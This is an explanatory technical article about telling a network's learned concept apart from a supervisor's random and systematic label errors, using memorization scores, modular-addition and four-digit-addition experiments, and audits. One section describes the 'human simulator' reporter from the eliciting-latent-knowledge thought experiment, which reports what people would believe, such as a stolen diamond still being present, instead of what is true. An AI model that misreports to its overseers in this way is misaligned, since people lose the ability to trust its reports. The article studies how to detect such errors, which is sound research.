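# Telling learned concepts apart from a supervisor's mistakes inside a trained neural network

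## Concepts, one-off label errors and systematic supervisor errors

Most neural networks learn their tasks from examples that already have answers. A radiologist marks scans as healthy or diseased, paid raters pick the better of two chatbot replies, or an older model writes answers for a newer one. The supervisor is the person, group or model that provides these answers, which are called labels, and the student is the network that learns from them. The student also learns some of the supervisor's mistakes. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks work internally, have methods for finding out what a network has learned, but it is less clear whether those methods can separate a supervisor's mistakes from what the supervisor meant to teach.

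The answer matters more as developers give models work that people find hard to check. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents doing safety research will make systematic errors if they are trained on systematically flawed human judgement. They also argue that human reviewers are unlikely to catch these errors, because training favours whatever human judges approve. They don't test this experimentally, but their argument describes the situation an auditor would face.

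### How a network learns from labels

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. An input, such as a photograph or a sentence, enters as a list of numbers. The first layer multiplies these numbers by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple fixed function. Each later layer does the same to the previous layer's results, and the last layer produces an output, such as a probability for each possible label. The intermediate results are called activations. The weights are fixed after training, but the activations depend on the input.

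A network's weights start out random, and training adjusts them. A training program runs labelled examples through the network and computes the loss, a number that grows as the outputs depart from the labels. It then computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The program shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this process many thousands of times. Developers test the network on held-out inputs, which they kept out of training, to see whether it has learned anything general.

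The loss compares the network's output with a label without checking whether the label is correct, so a wrong label changes the weights in the same way as a right one. This is important for reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Developers use a reward model's scores to train a chatbot, so a mistake in people's ratings can pass into the reward model and then into the chatbot.

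### What a set of labels contains

A student network can learn three things from its supervisor. The concept is the rule the supervisor meant to teach, which gives correct answers on new inputs. A one-off error is a wrong label that follows no pattern, such as one caused by a slip of the mouse, and the network can fit it only by memorising that example. A quirk is an error that the supervisor makes repeatedly, in a pattern the network could learn. A rater who favours long answers has a quirk, and so does a radiologist who always misses the same type of fracture. A student has absorbed a quirk if it reproduces that quirk on inputs outside its training set.

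Other fields make a similar distinction. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) separates random errors, which push annotations in no particular direction, from systematic ones, which depart from the intended meaning in a predictable way. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) describes the three standard categories of label noise in machine learning. Noise is "completely at random" if every example has the same chance of a wrong label, "at random" if the chance depends only on the true class, and "not at random" if it also depends on the example's features. Quirks mostly belong in the "not at random" category, but so do other errors. For example, a blurred photograph is more likely to be mislabeled than a sharp one, but if the wrong labels follow no pattern, there is no wrong rule for a network to learn.

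Real labels contain both one-off and systematic errors. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, divided labelling error into the difficulty of the item, the stable tendencies of the annotator, and passing noise such as fatigue. They fitted this model to 500 pairs of sentences that four annotators had labelled for whether one sentence follows from the other. On the model's log-odds scale, the standard deviation was 0.74 between items, 0.30 between annotators and 0.22 between labelling rounds. The errors therefore had structure, but the model counts a label as wrong when it differs from the annotators' consensus, so a mistake that most of them shared would pass as correct. To catch a shared mistake, an auditor needs trusted labels, which are known to be right and come from a source independent of the supervisor.

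### Fitting labels that have no pattern

Neural networks can learn labels that make no sense. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained ordinary networks on standard image collections whose labels they had replaced with random ones. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the Inception network fitted 100% of the random labels. Its accuracy on held-out images was 9.78%, about the same as guessing. With the true labels, the same network also fitted 100% of the training set, but its accuracy on held-out images was 85.75%. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger version fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

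A perfect fit to the training labels is therefore no evidence that a network has learned a concept. Theorists still discuss why the same networks do so well on new inputs when the labels are real, for example in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026).

Zhang and colleagues also trained networks with only a fraction of the labels corrupted. The networks again fitted all the training labels, and their accuracy on held-out images fell steadily as the fraction grew, so they were learning the remaining signal while also memorizing the noise. Training usually picks up consistent structure first and fits corrupted labels later, as *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) describes. This gives practitioners a reason to stop training early.

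Early stopping is a poor defence against quirks, though, because a quirk is a consistent pattern. *Generation and Analysis of Feature-Dependent Pseudo Noise for Training Deep Neural Networks* (2021) compared label errors that depended on image features with random errors. Networks fitted the feature-dependent errors from the start of training, along with the correct labels. When half the labels in the harder dataset were randomly wrong, training accuracy stayed very low. The feature-dependent errors were another network's own mistakes, which may make them unusually easy for a network to copy, and human quirks could be harder. However, *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) supports the same conclusion. Networks coped easily with uniform random noise, and feature-dependent noise harmed them more than noise that depended only on the class.

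### The memorization score

To say that a network has "stored" an example, one needs a definition that separates storing from learning. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, supplied the one now in common use. It compares two training runs, one with the example and one without. For a training procedure $A$, a training set $S$, and the example numbered $i$, with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$, the score is

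$$\text{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{h \sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

Here $h$ is a trained network and $S^{\setminus i}$ is the training set without example $i$. The first term is the probability that the network gives the label $y_i$ when the example is in the training set, and the second is that probability when the example is absent. Both probabilities reflect the randomness in training, such as the choice of starting weights. A score near 1 means the network gives this label only because it trained on this example. A score near 0 usually means the rest of the data already led to the same answer.

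Computing the score directly would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 examples. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), Feldman and Zhang estimated it with far fewer. They trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, giving each network a random 70% of the data. For every image, they then compared the networks trained with it to those trained without it. The estimated scores of 18,099 images were above 0.25.

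Many of these images had correct labels. The images with high scores were a mixture of mislabelled, ambiguous and unusual ones, as Feldman's theory predicts. If a class contains many rare varieties, the training set may hold only one example of some of them. A network has to memorize that example to do well on the next one of its kind, and it cannot distinguish the example from an outlier. When Feldman and Zhang removed 964 memorized images that strongly affected particular test images, test accuracy fell by about 2.5 percentage points. A high score is therefore a reason to check a label, but it does not show that the label is wrong.

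### Ten thousand labels, a thousand of them wrong

The score has a more serious weakness for an auditor, which an invented example illustrates. A supervisor compares 10,000 pairs of answers and marks the better one in each. In 500 pairs, scattered at random, the supervisor marks the wrong answer by accident. In another 500, the label is wrong because the supervisor followed the rule "the longer answer wins". The supervisor applies this rule to all medical questions and no others, which makes it learnable. A network then trains until it fits every label.

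Removing one random flip and retraining the network gives a score near 1, because the network learns the concept from the remaining data and now picks the better answer in that pair, contradicting the flipped label. Removing one rule-driven flip instead gives a score near 0. The network still picks the longer answer, because it learns the rule from the other 499 flips and from the medical pairs in which the longer answer happened to be better.

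| Type of label | Chance of fitting it, example present | Chance of fitting it, example absent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label, ordinary pair | near 1 | near 1 | near 0 |
| Random flip | near 1 | near 0 | near 1 |
| Flip by the rule | near 1 | near 1 | near 0 |

This measure cannot distinguish the rule-driven errors from correct labels. Removing all the medical pairs at once would expose the errors, but the auditor would need to know which pairs to remove, which is most of what the audit was supposed to find out.

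Measurements on a real language model show the same effect on a smaller scale. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, trained 1,000 copies of a model with 1.3 billion weights, each on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. Some records were unique, and others came in groups of five near-duplicates. They measured a score closely related to Feldman's, the drop in loss on a record from including it in training. It averaged 1.41 for the unique records and 0.50 for those with near-duplicates, so having four near-duplicates cut the score to about a third. Yet the model reproduced the near-duplicated answers far better, with an average text-overlap score of 0.36 against 0.07. These numbers do not apply directly to a quirk, because near-duplicates share almost all their wording and examples of a quirk share only a pattern. Still,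 499 companions should have a large effect.

Random label errors take more information to record than a systematic error. Recording which 500 of 10,000 labels were randomly flipped takes roughly 2,860 bits, whereas the rule about medical questions fits in a short sentence. A model has room for either. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates from random data that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per weight, so the random flips would need the capacity of about 800 weights. The paper divides what a model holds into generalization, which is information about the process that generated the data, and unintended memorization, which is information about the particular dataset. In practice, it uses a second model, called the reference model, to stand for the true process. A supervisor's quirk could therefore fall into either category, depending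 on the reference model. If the reference model learned from the same supervisor, it would predict the quirk too, and the quirk would count as generalization. The quirk would show up as unintended memorization only if the reference model didn't share it.

### Reporting what is so and predicting what a person would say

A student might learn to predict its supervisor in general, not just copy one bad rule. In the Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explore this possibility with a thought experiment about an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. Another part, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on cases simple enough for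 them to judge.

Two different reporters would do well in this training. The "direct translator" converts the information inside the predictor into an answer in human terms. The "human simulator" gives the answer a person would reach from watching the video. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and leaves the camera showing a false image of it. To forecast that image correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere. The direct translator therefore answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is there.

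The honest reporter and the human simulator agree wherever people judge correctly, so correct labels cannot favour either. Systematically wrong labels favour the human simulator, because it matches the supervisor's mistakes as well as the correct answers and so reaches a lower loss. Christiano and colleagues estimate that if 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, the error rate must be well below one in 10,000. The supervisor of the medical pairs makes systematic errors in one label out of twenty.

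They nevertheless treat bad data as the lesser problem, partly because the two reporters would score equally well even on perfect data, and partly because they see promising ways to clean the data. They suggest, among other things, using influence functions (estimates of how a model's behaviour would change if one example had more or less weight) to find the few labels that tip training towards the human simulator, then discarding or rechecking them. This could work for a handful of decisive labels, but it looks much weaker against 500 labels that follow one rule, because no single one of them is decisive.

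A network can absorb a quirk without learning anything as elaborate as a human simulator. The network in the medical example needs only a narrow rule about length, and it would not reproduce errors that the supervisor never displayed in the labels. Whether it learns a quirk or a human simulator, a network may still compute what it would need for the correct answer and then output something else. An auditor would then have that computation to look for inside the network.

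### What an audit has to show

An auditor who suspects that a network has learned a supervisor's systematic error has to show that the network reproduces the error on held-out inputs, identify the part of the network that carries it, and show that removing that part restores correct answers.

Held-out inputs are needed because a network can reproduce any wrong label in its training data by memorizing it. EleutherAI, a research group that has trained strong models on weaker models' labels, notes that a student's copying of its supervisor's flaws shows up on a separate test set, while overfitting to single examples would not. The test set needs trusted labels. If the supervisor of the medical pairs also labelled the test set, it would mark the network's length-driven answers as correct, and the network would be marked wrong only where the supervisor had slipped at random and the network was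 right.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, ran a behavioural test of this type on real reward models and on chatbots acting as judges. In the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers used list formatting, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. The researchers then wrote new pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, and asked people to judge them as well. The reward models preferred the list version in 89.5% of cases. This may not be an error, because the people judging the new pairs mostly preferred the lists too. For vague answers and for jargon, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. Behavioural tests can show that a network has a preference, but a person still has to decide whether that preference is part of the concept.

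Finding where the error is carried means identifying particular weights or activations. A probe, a small classifier trained to read some property from a network's activations, is not enough for this, because it may detect the length of an answer in a network that doesn't use length when it chooses. Methods for finding stored examples may not find rules either. A one-off error may sit in weights that matter for little else, whereas most of the weights and activations that carry a quirk could also carry the concept.

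Removal, or ablation, tests whether the part that the auditor found produces the error. The auditor sets the part to zero or cuts it out, then runs the held-out inputs again. The network now has to answer well over half of the affected medical pairs correctly, and its accuracy on the other questions has to hold up. A drop in quirk-driven answers isn't enough, because a network reduced to guessing between two answers would also produce one and would get half of the pairs right. If the network meets both conditions, the auditor has also learned that the concept was already available for those inputs and that the quirk was overriding it.

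## Modular addition trained on partly wrong answers

Unlike for most tasks, researchers know what a correct solution to a small arithmetic problem looks like inside a network, because they can write down weights that solve it. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, used one such problem, modular addition, to find where a network stores the wrong answers it has memorized. They trained networks with some of the answers replaced at random, scored every neuron by how closely it resembled the known solution, and removed neurons to see which answers changed.

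### The task and the network

Addition modulo 97 uses the numbers 0 to 96, and sums wrap round at 97 like hours on a clock, so 60 + 50 gives 13. There are 9,409 possible pairs of numbers and 97 answers. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4, so it has to learn the structure from the examples.

The main network has one hidden layer of 500 neurons, the units that do the calculation. Neuron $k$ has a weight $U_{km}$ for each possible first number $m$, a weight $V_{kn}$ for each second number $n$, and a weight $W_{qk}$ for each answer $q$. It adds its two input weights and squares the sum. The network then gives each answer the score

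$$f_q(m,n)=\sum_{k} W_{qk}\,(U_{km}+V_{kn})^2$$

and outputs the answer with the highest score.

In the central experiments, Doshi and colleagues trained networks on half of the pairs, about 4,700, and replaced 35% of the training answers with numbers drawn at random from all 97. These are one-off errors, since no rule connects them. The other half, with correct answers, was the test set.

Networks often fit the training examples in tasks like this long before they get unseen examples right. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on half of the table for division modulo 97. It fitted that half almost perfectly within 1,000 training steps, but took close to a million to do as well on the other half. They called this late jump in test accuracy grokking. In networks trained on modular addition, the weights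 change from irregular values to regular waves when grokking happens.

### The periodic solution

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, worked out what those waves do. In his solution, each neuron has one frequency $s_k$, a whole number that says how many times its weights rise and fall between 0 and 96. Apart from a constant, the weights are

$$U_{km}=\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi s_k m}{97}+a_k\right),\quad V_{kn}=\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi s_k n}{97}+b_k\right),\quad W_{qk}=\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi s_k q}{97}+a_k+b_k\right)$$

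The phases $a_k$ and $b_k$, which set where each wave starts, are random. The phase of the output wave has to be their sum.

Squaring $U_{km}+V_{kn}$ produces the product of two cosines, and a product of cosines contains the cosine of the sum of their angles. That term depends on $m+n$. Multiplying it by the output weight cancels the phases and leaves

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi s_k (m+n-q)}{97}\right)$$

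If $q$ is the correct answer, this term has its maximum value in every neuron, whatever the frequency. For any other $q$, the terms have different signs at different frequencies and mostly cancel. The remaining terms from the squaring still contain random phases, so they also cancel when there are enough neurons.

Training finds approximately this solution. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, describe the result as a majority vote among noisy neurons. They also explain why each neuron ends up with a single frequency. Several frequencies grow in the neuron at first, and the one that starts strongest and with the best-aligned phases outgrows the rest.

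### Scoring a neuron

A neuron that takes part in this solution has wave-shaped weights, and a neuron that stores arbitrary answers has no reason to. Doshi and colleagues measured the difference with the inverse participation ratio, which they borrowed from physics. A Fourier transform rewrites a list of 97 weights as a sum of waves and gives a coefficient $c_j$ for each frequency. The ratio is

$$\text{IPR}=\frac{\sum_j |c_j|^4}{\left(\sum_j |c_j|^2\right)^2}$$

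If all 97 coefficients have the same size $c$, the spectrum is flat and the ratio is $97c^4/(97c^2)^2 = 1/97$, or about 0.01. If only one coefficient is nonzero, the ratio is $c^4/(c^2)^2 = 1$. A cosine wave appears in the full transform at both $s$ and $97-s$, so its ratio is 1 if the two count as one frequency and 1/2 otherwise. The ranking of neurons is much the same either way. A neuron's score is the average of the ratios for its $U$, $V$ and $W$ weights.

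### From memorizing errors to correcting them

Doshi and colleagues varied the amount of training data, the share of wrong answers and the strength of regularization (techniques that discourage a network from memorizing). They sorted the trained networks by two accuracies. Training accuracy is measured against the answers in the training data, including the random wrong ones, so a network that solved every problem correctly would score about 65% when 35% of those answers are wrong. The table gives their cut-offs for that case.

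| Outcome | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence: learns the rule and memorizes the errors | 90% or more | 90% or more | No regularization |
| Partial inversion: corrects some of the errors | 70% to 90% | 90% or more | Moderate weight decay |
| Full inversion: corrects nearly all of them | Below 70% | 90% or more | Stronger weight decay |
| Memorization: fits everything, learns no usable rule | 90% or more | Below 90%, usually near guessing | Very many errors or very little data |
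| Forgetting or confusion: fails at both | Below 90% | Below 90% | Extreme weight decay or dropout |

The inverted networks had higher accuracy on test data than on training data because they output the true sum where the training label was wrong. With plenty of data, partial inversion occurred even without regularization.

Doshi and colleagues plotted the scores for individual examples with wrong labels. In those examples, the corrupted label and the true sum stood out from the other answers. The corrupted label scored higher under coexistence, the two scored about the same under partial inversion, and the true sum scored much higher under full inversion. A network that outputs a memorized error may therefore also have computed the correct answer.

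### Removing neurons from either end

In the coexistence networks, the neuron scores formed two groups, one high and one low. Doshi and colleagues suspected that the high-scoring neurons implemented the rule and the low-scoring ones stored the errors. To test this, they pruned a network starting from the lowest-scoring neurons and, separately, starting from the highest-scoring ones.

Removing neurons from the lowest score upwards gradually stopped the network from reproducing the wrong labels, while its accuracy on the test set and on the correctly labelled training pairs stayed high. Removing them from the highest score downwards reduced accuracy on both, but the network went on reproducing the wrong labels. Both results are needed because the first alone could mean that memorized answers are simply more fragile than the rule.

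Pruning the periodic neurons from a partially inverted network also made it reproduce more of the wrong labels. The network had stored these labels, but the periodic neurons, which carried the rule, had kept them out of its output. Without much weight decay, though, the low-scoring neurons both memorized labels and helped cancel the leftover terms in the periodic solution. This cancellation affected the loss more than the accuracy.

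### How regularization suppresses the errors

Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each training step, so a neuron lasts only if the training examples keep restoring its weights. Correct examples all push the weights towards the same waves, whereas random errors push them in no common direction. At the central setting, raising weight decay from 0 to 5 and then to 15 took the network from coexistence to partial and then full inversion, and the low-scoring neurons almost disappeared. At a weight decay of 20, the network first learned the rule and then lost it as its weights shrank towards zero. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) supports this account with measurements on addition modulo 113. With 10% of the labels wrong, the growth of the most wave-like neurons came almost entirely from the correct examples.

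Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training. The periodic solution needs only about 49 frequencies, so a network of 500 neurons can have roughly ten neurons for each, and losing a few does little harm. Memorized answers lack this redundancy, so dropout also shifts neurons towards high scores. It worked much less well in networks with other designs.

Batch normalization rescales each neuron's output using its average and spread over a batch of examples, then multiplies it by a learned factor. This method left the distribution of scores almost unchanged. The low-scoring neurons were still there when the network corrected all the errors, but training had given them small factors. An auditor who counted only low-scoring neurons would wrongly conclude that the errors still affected the answers.

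### Rules and errors inside the same neurons

Later work suggests that the clean split between neurons depends partly on the squaring function. *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* (Liu and Lu, 2026) studied networks that use ReLU, a more common function that replaces negative values with zero. Pruning neurons by the inverse participation ratio improved test accuracy only modestly when many labels were wrong. Keeping every neuron but only the strongest frequency in each one's weights restored near-perfect test accuracy, even when 80% of the training labels were wrong. The rule and the stored errors were largely in the same neurons, at different frequencies.

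The filter had a weaker effect on a transformer. Keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in its output layer cut its accuracy on the wrong labels from 100% to 36.8% and raised test accuracy from 76.8% to 87.8%.

A network can even contain most of the rule while its outputs show no sign of it. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained ReLU networks on 30% of the pairs modulo 97, with 30% of those labels wrong. The networks got 0.40% of the held-out sums right, which is worse than guessing. Swaroop then read the main frequency and the phases from each neuron and replaced its weights with ideal waves of the same frequency and phases. The rebuilt networks got 95.8% right. The original networks belong in the "memorization" row of the table if judged by their outputs, so a network with that label may still have learned most of the rule.

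### A supervisor who always answers one too high

All of these experiments used errors without a usable pattern. A supervisor who always answers one too high, giving 14 for 60 + 50, would get every label wrong but follow a regular rule. None of these studies trained a network on such labels, but the effect on the score can be predicted from the mathematics of the periodic solution.

To produce the quirk, each output wave only has to move along by one place:

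$$W_{qk}=\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi s_k (q-1)}{97}+a_k+b_k\right)$$

The term that singles out the answer now peaks at $q=m+n+1$. Shifting a wave changes its phase but not the strength of any frequency. The inverse participation ratio depends only on those strengths, so it stays exactly the same for every neuron.

Training wouldn't reveal the difference either. The network treats the answers as unrelated symbols, so a run with this supervisor is the same as a run with a correct one, except that 13 is renamed 14, 14 is renamed 15 and so on. If the supervisor also made random slips, the scores would again form two groups, and pruning the low-scoring neurons would remove the slips but leave the quirk. Weight decay would replace the slips with answers that are one too high. The finished network would score close to 100% on a test set labelled by the same supervisor and close to 0% on trusted labels.

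A supervisor who is wrong only some of the time would be nearly as hard to detect. Gromov's solution extends to any rule that changes the first number in some fixed way before adding the second, so it covers a supervisor who answers one too high only when the first number is above 48. In that solution, the $U$ weights are distorted waves but the $V$ and $W$ weights are still perfect waves, so a neuron still gets at least two thirds of the maximum score.

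The order in which a network fits its labels is no better as a warning sign. Liu and Lu found that networks trained on the whole training set at every step fit random wrong labels slightly before the correct ones, the reverse of the usual order. Wang and colleagues attribute this to repeated answers. In a correct addition table, each answer occurs once for a given first number, but random answers sometimes repeat, and examples that share both a number and an answer reinforce each other early in training. The one-too-high table has no such repeats, so it would look like the correct one by this measure.

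The quirk does show up in the phases. In a correct network, the output phase equals the sum of the two input phases, and Swaroop found that this held almost exactly for the strongly periodic neurons at every noise level. The one-too-high supervisor would shift the output phase by about 3.7 degrees times the neuron's frequency, or 37 degrees at frequency 10. But an auditor would need to know that the task was plain addition to recognize that shift as an error, and an auditor who knew that could check a few sums instead.

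### Knowing the solution in advance

Even when the errors are random, the score is useful only if researchers know what pattern to look for. They use it to detect waves because Gromov had already shown that waves solve addition. Doshi and colleagues found almost the same range of outcomes for multiplication modulo 97, yet Liu and Lu saw no noticeable improvement when they used the ratio to prune multiplication networks. Power and colleagues' account of the task suggests why. Every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of one particular number, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents. A multiplication network could therefore have regular waves that are visible only when the numbers are ordered by exponent.

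Liu and Lu also tried a score that requires no assumptions about waves. It measures the largest contribution a neuron could make to any answer, and it helped with multiplication. On addition, it performed about as well as the ratio and much worse than the frequency filter. It would be useless against the one-too-high supervisor because the strongest neurons would encode that supervisor's rule.

Wang and colleagues have a method for predicting the right pattern from the training data before training starts. For XOR, an operation that compares two numbers bit by bit, the method correctly predicted a different family of patterns, called the Hadamard basis. With this method, an auditor might not need to know the algorithm, but the prediction comes from the supervisor's labels. For the one-too-high supervisor, it would predict the same waves as for correct addition.

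## Four-digit addition, where wrong answers reuse the correct computation

Doshi and colleagues' networks kept memorized errors largely separate from the rule. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, found much less separation in small transformers trained on ordinary addition. These networks computed the correct answer even when they then output a memorized wrong one, and the wrong answers partly depended on that computation.

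### Two tasks with planted errors

The first task was to add two numbers between 1000 and 4999. The network trained on 40,000 sums, of which 2,000, or 5%, had a random wrong answer. Each wrong answer differed from the correct one in every digit, so the network could not get any part of it by adding correctly.

The second task used questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The training text states separately that Drew mentors Adam and that Drew has a crush on Helen, so a model has to identify Drew, the "bridge entity", to get the answer, Helen. Of the 6,400 training questions, 320 had a randomly chosen person as their answer.

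A transformer reads its input as a sequence of tokens, which in the addition task are single digits and symbols. It keeps a list of activations for each token, and every layer adds something to these lists. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and a block of ordinary neurons. After the last layer, a final step turns the last token's list into a score for each possible next token. The addition network had four layers, the network for the relational questions had eight, and both started from random weights.

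Du and colleagues focused on the first token of each answer. When they gave the network the correct first digit of a sum it had memorized wrongly, it produced the remaining digits with almost perfect accuracy.

### The correct answer comes first

By training step 4,000, the addition network gave correct answers to almost all the wrongly labelled sums, although it had never seen those answers. After step 5,000 it began to give the wrong labels instead. By the end of training it reproduced nearly all the wrong labels and still got nearly all unseen sums right. The relational network followed the same order, though it never reached 100% on the wrongly labelled questions.

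In the first phase, the network did about as well on the wrongly labelled sums as on unseen ones, as expected if it had not yet stored their labels. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024) similarly found, in *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?*, that a language model's accuracy on training items before it memorized them closely predicted its accuracy on test items.

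Networks usually learn in this order, fitting patterns before noise. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) had already reported it from experiments on small images. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) reports it on photographs with 40% of the labels flipped at random, and proves why it happens in a simple linear classifier. At the start of training, all examples affect the weights about equally, so the correctly labelled majority determines which way the weights move. Once the classifier fits those examples, their gradients shrink, while the wrongly labelled examples still produce large gradients that eventually dominate.

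Grokking is one exception. Another occurs in modular addition, where the network at first matches a larger share of the randomly wrong labels than of the correct ones. Liu and Lu also saw this on images of handwritten digits, but only briefly. With 5% of the labels wrong, their network matched 10.87% of the wrong labels and 2.86% of the correct ones after one pass through the data. After the second pass, it matched 6.47% of the wrong labels and 46.29% of the correct ones.

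### Reading the answer before the last layer

A network that has memorized a wrong answer might skip the addition and look the answer up, or it might do the addition and then replace the result. Du and colleagues distinguished these possibilities with the logit lens, which applies the network's final step to an earlier layer, as if the layers in between did not exist. If $h_\ell$ is the last token's list of activations after layer $\ell$, the lens computes

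$$z_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)$$

where $\mathrm{LN}$ is the network's final rescaling and $W_U$ is the matrix that converts activations into token scores. The token with the highest score is the answer at that depth.

At layer 2, the lens found the correct first digit for about 50% of the memorized sums and the memorized wrong digit for about 10%. Always guessing the most common first digit would be right about 22% of the time. At layer 3, the final layer, the lens found the correct digit for about 0% of the sums and the wrong digit for about 100%. The network had therefore computed the correct digit in many cases and then overwritten it in the final layer.

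For the relational questions, a trained probe found the correct person at layer 5 in over 30% of memorized cases, against 5% by chance. A probe would have been less convincing for addition, because it could learn which first digit usually follows from each pair of leading digits and so reach about 50% accuracy by itself. The logit lens isn't trained, so it can't add knowledge in this way, but it can miss information. *LLM Microscope* (2025) explains that intermediate activations are often not in the form the final step expects, and that a variant called the tuned lens trains a small translation for each layer to correct this.

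### Overlapping circuits

The lens shows that the correct answer is present, but not that the wrong answer makes any use of it. For that, Du and colleagues turned to activation patching, in which researchers replace one component's activation with its value from another run and see how the output changes. They run the network on a first input and on a second one, then run the first again with the replacement in place. The result is a faithfulness score,

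$$F=\frac{\ell_{\text{patched}}-\ell_{\text{corrupt}}}{\ell_{\text{clean}}-\ell_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

where each $\ell$ is the average score of the first input's answer: in the normal run ("clean"), in the run on the second input ("corrupt") and in the run with the replacement ("patched"). A value near 1 means that the component hardly matters for this answer, and a value near 0 means that the answer depends on it.

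The researchers used gradients to estimate every connection's effect at once, because patching each one in turn would be slow. They then kept the connections needed to preserve a chosen share of the answer's score, up to 99%, a set called a circuit. They extracted one circuit for correct answers to unseen questions and another for memorized wrong answers. The two overlapped heavily, and the circuit for correct answers often lay entirely inside the circuit for wrong answers.

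In the addition task, this evidence is weaker than it seems because the memorization circuit included so many connections that it would overlap with almost any other circuit.

### Erasing the person in the middle

The relational task allowed a more direct test. A network that has stored a wrong answer to the question about Adam's mentor can give that answer without first identifying the mentor as Drew. Du and colleagues trained probes to read the bridge entity (here, Drew) from the activations at a given layer, removed the directions the probes used, and repeated this until a new probe was right less than 10% of the time. They then let the network finish its computation.

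Erasing the bridge entity made the network much less likely to answer unseen questions correctly. It also substantially reduced the probability of the memorized wrong answers, especially at layer 2, although this effect was smaller. The network was therefore using the bridge entity, which is the result of the first reasoning step, to retrieve wrong answers unrelated to it.

In the addition network, the researchers disabled attention heads by making each token attend only to itself. Disabling the heads that read the two leading digits made the network much worse at correct addition and somewhat worse at recalling wrong answers. Disabling the heads that read the second digits hurt recall about as much but hurt correct addition only mildly. This makes sense because the first digit of a sum depends mostly on the leading digits, whereas recognizing one particular sum requires all the digits. The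 memorized answers drew on many inputs, so an auditor could not remove them by cutting a single connection.

### One neuron and the sum 3536 + 4028

To see how one neuron can serve both purposes, the researchers looked at what it did for the same sum before the network memorized the wrong answer. They used a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved at training step 1,000. For each neuron in the finished network, they substituted its activation from the checkpoint and measured how much this reduced support for the memorized answer.

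One of the wrongly labelled sums was 3536 + 4028, which equals 7564 but was labelled 6108. In the checkpoint, the most influential neuron for this sum was strongly active when the total lay between 2,000 and 4,000 or between 7,000 and 9,000, and its activation for this sum was 2.07. In the finished network, it responded to other sums in much the same way, with some added irregularity, but its activation for this sum was only 0.18. That drop helped the network output 6108 instead of 7564. Du and colleagues use the term "outlier heuristics" for such changes, in which a neuron keeps its general pattern except on a memorized example.

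They then restored the checkpoint's activations for all neurons in a layer at once. In the higher layers, this sharply reduced support for the memorized answers and barely affected unseen sums, on which accuracy was 100%. In the lower layers, even activations from an unrelated sum made little difference. However, the faithfulness score measures support for the wrong answer, so a drop in the score does not show how often the patched network gave the true sum.

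### What a comparison with a checkpoint can isolate

A network can make an error without having any components dedicated to it. Deleting the neuron in the example would remove the exception for one sum, but also the neuron's contribution to thousands of ordinary sums. Comparing the neuron with its counterpart in the checkpoint isolates the exception, and an auditor could do this without knowing how the network adds. However, the comparison requires an input on which the error occurs, and it shows only where the error takes effect. *Weight Patching* (2026) points out that activation patching finds where information starts to affect behaviour, while the weights that produce that information may be elsewhere.

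The checkpoint must also come from before the network learned the error. Such a checkpoint exists for random errors, which the network learns late, but may not exist for a quirk. Suppose that a supervisor labels every sum and never carries from the hundreds to the thousands, so that 3736 + 4428 becomes 7164 instead of 8164. The network would learn this rule along with the rest of addition. Nothing in the labels would teach it to compute 8164, so neither an earlier checkpoint nor the logit lens would be likely to reveal that answer. If the supervisor made this mistake only in some rare type of sum, the network might learn to carry first and pick up the exception later, and a checkpoint from in between could expose the quirk. Du and colleagues tested neither case.

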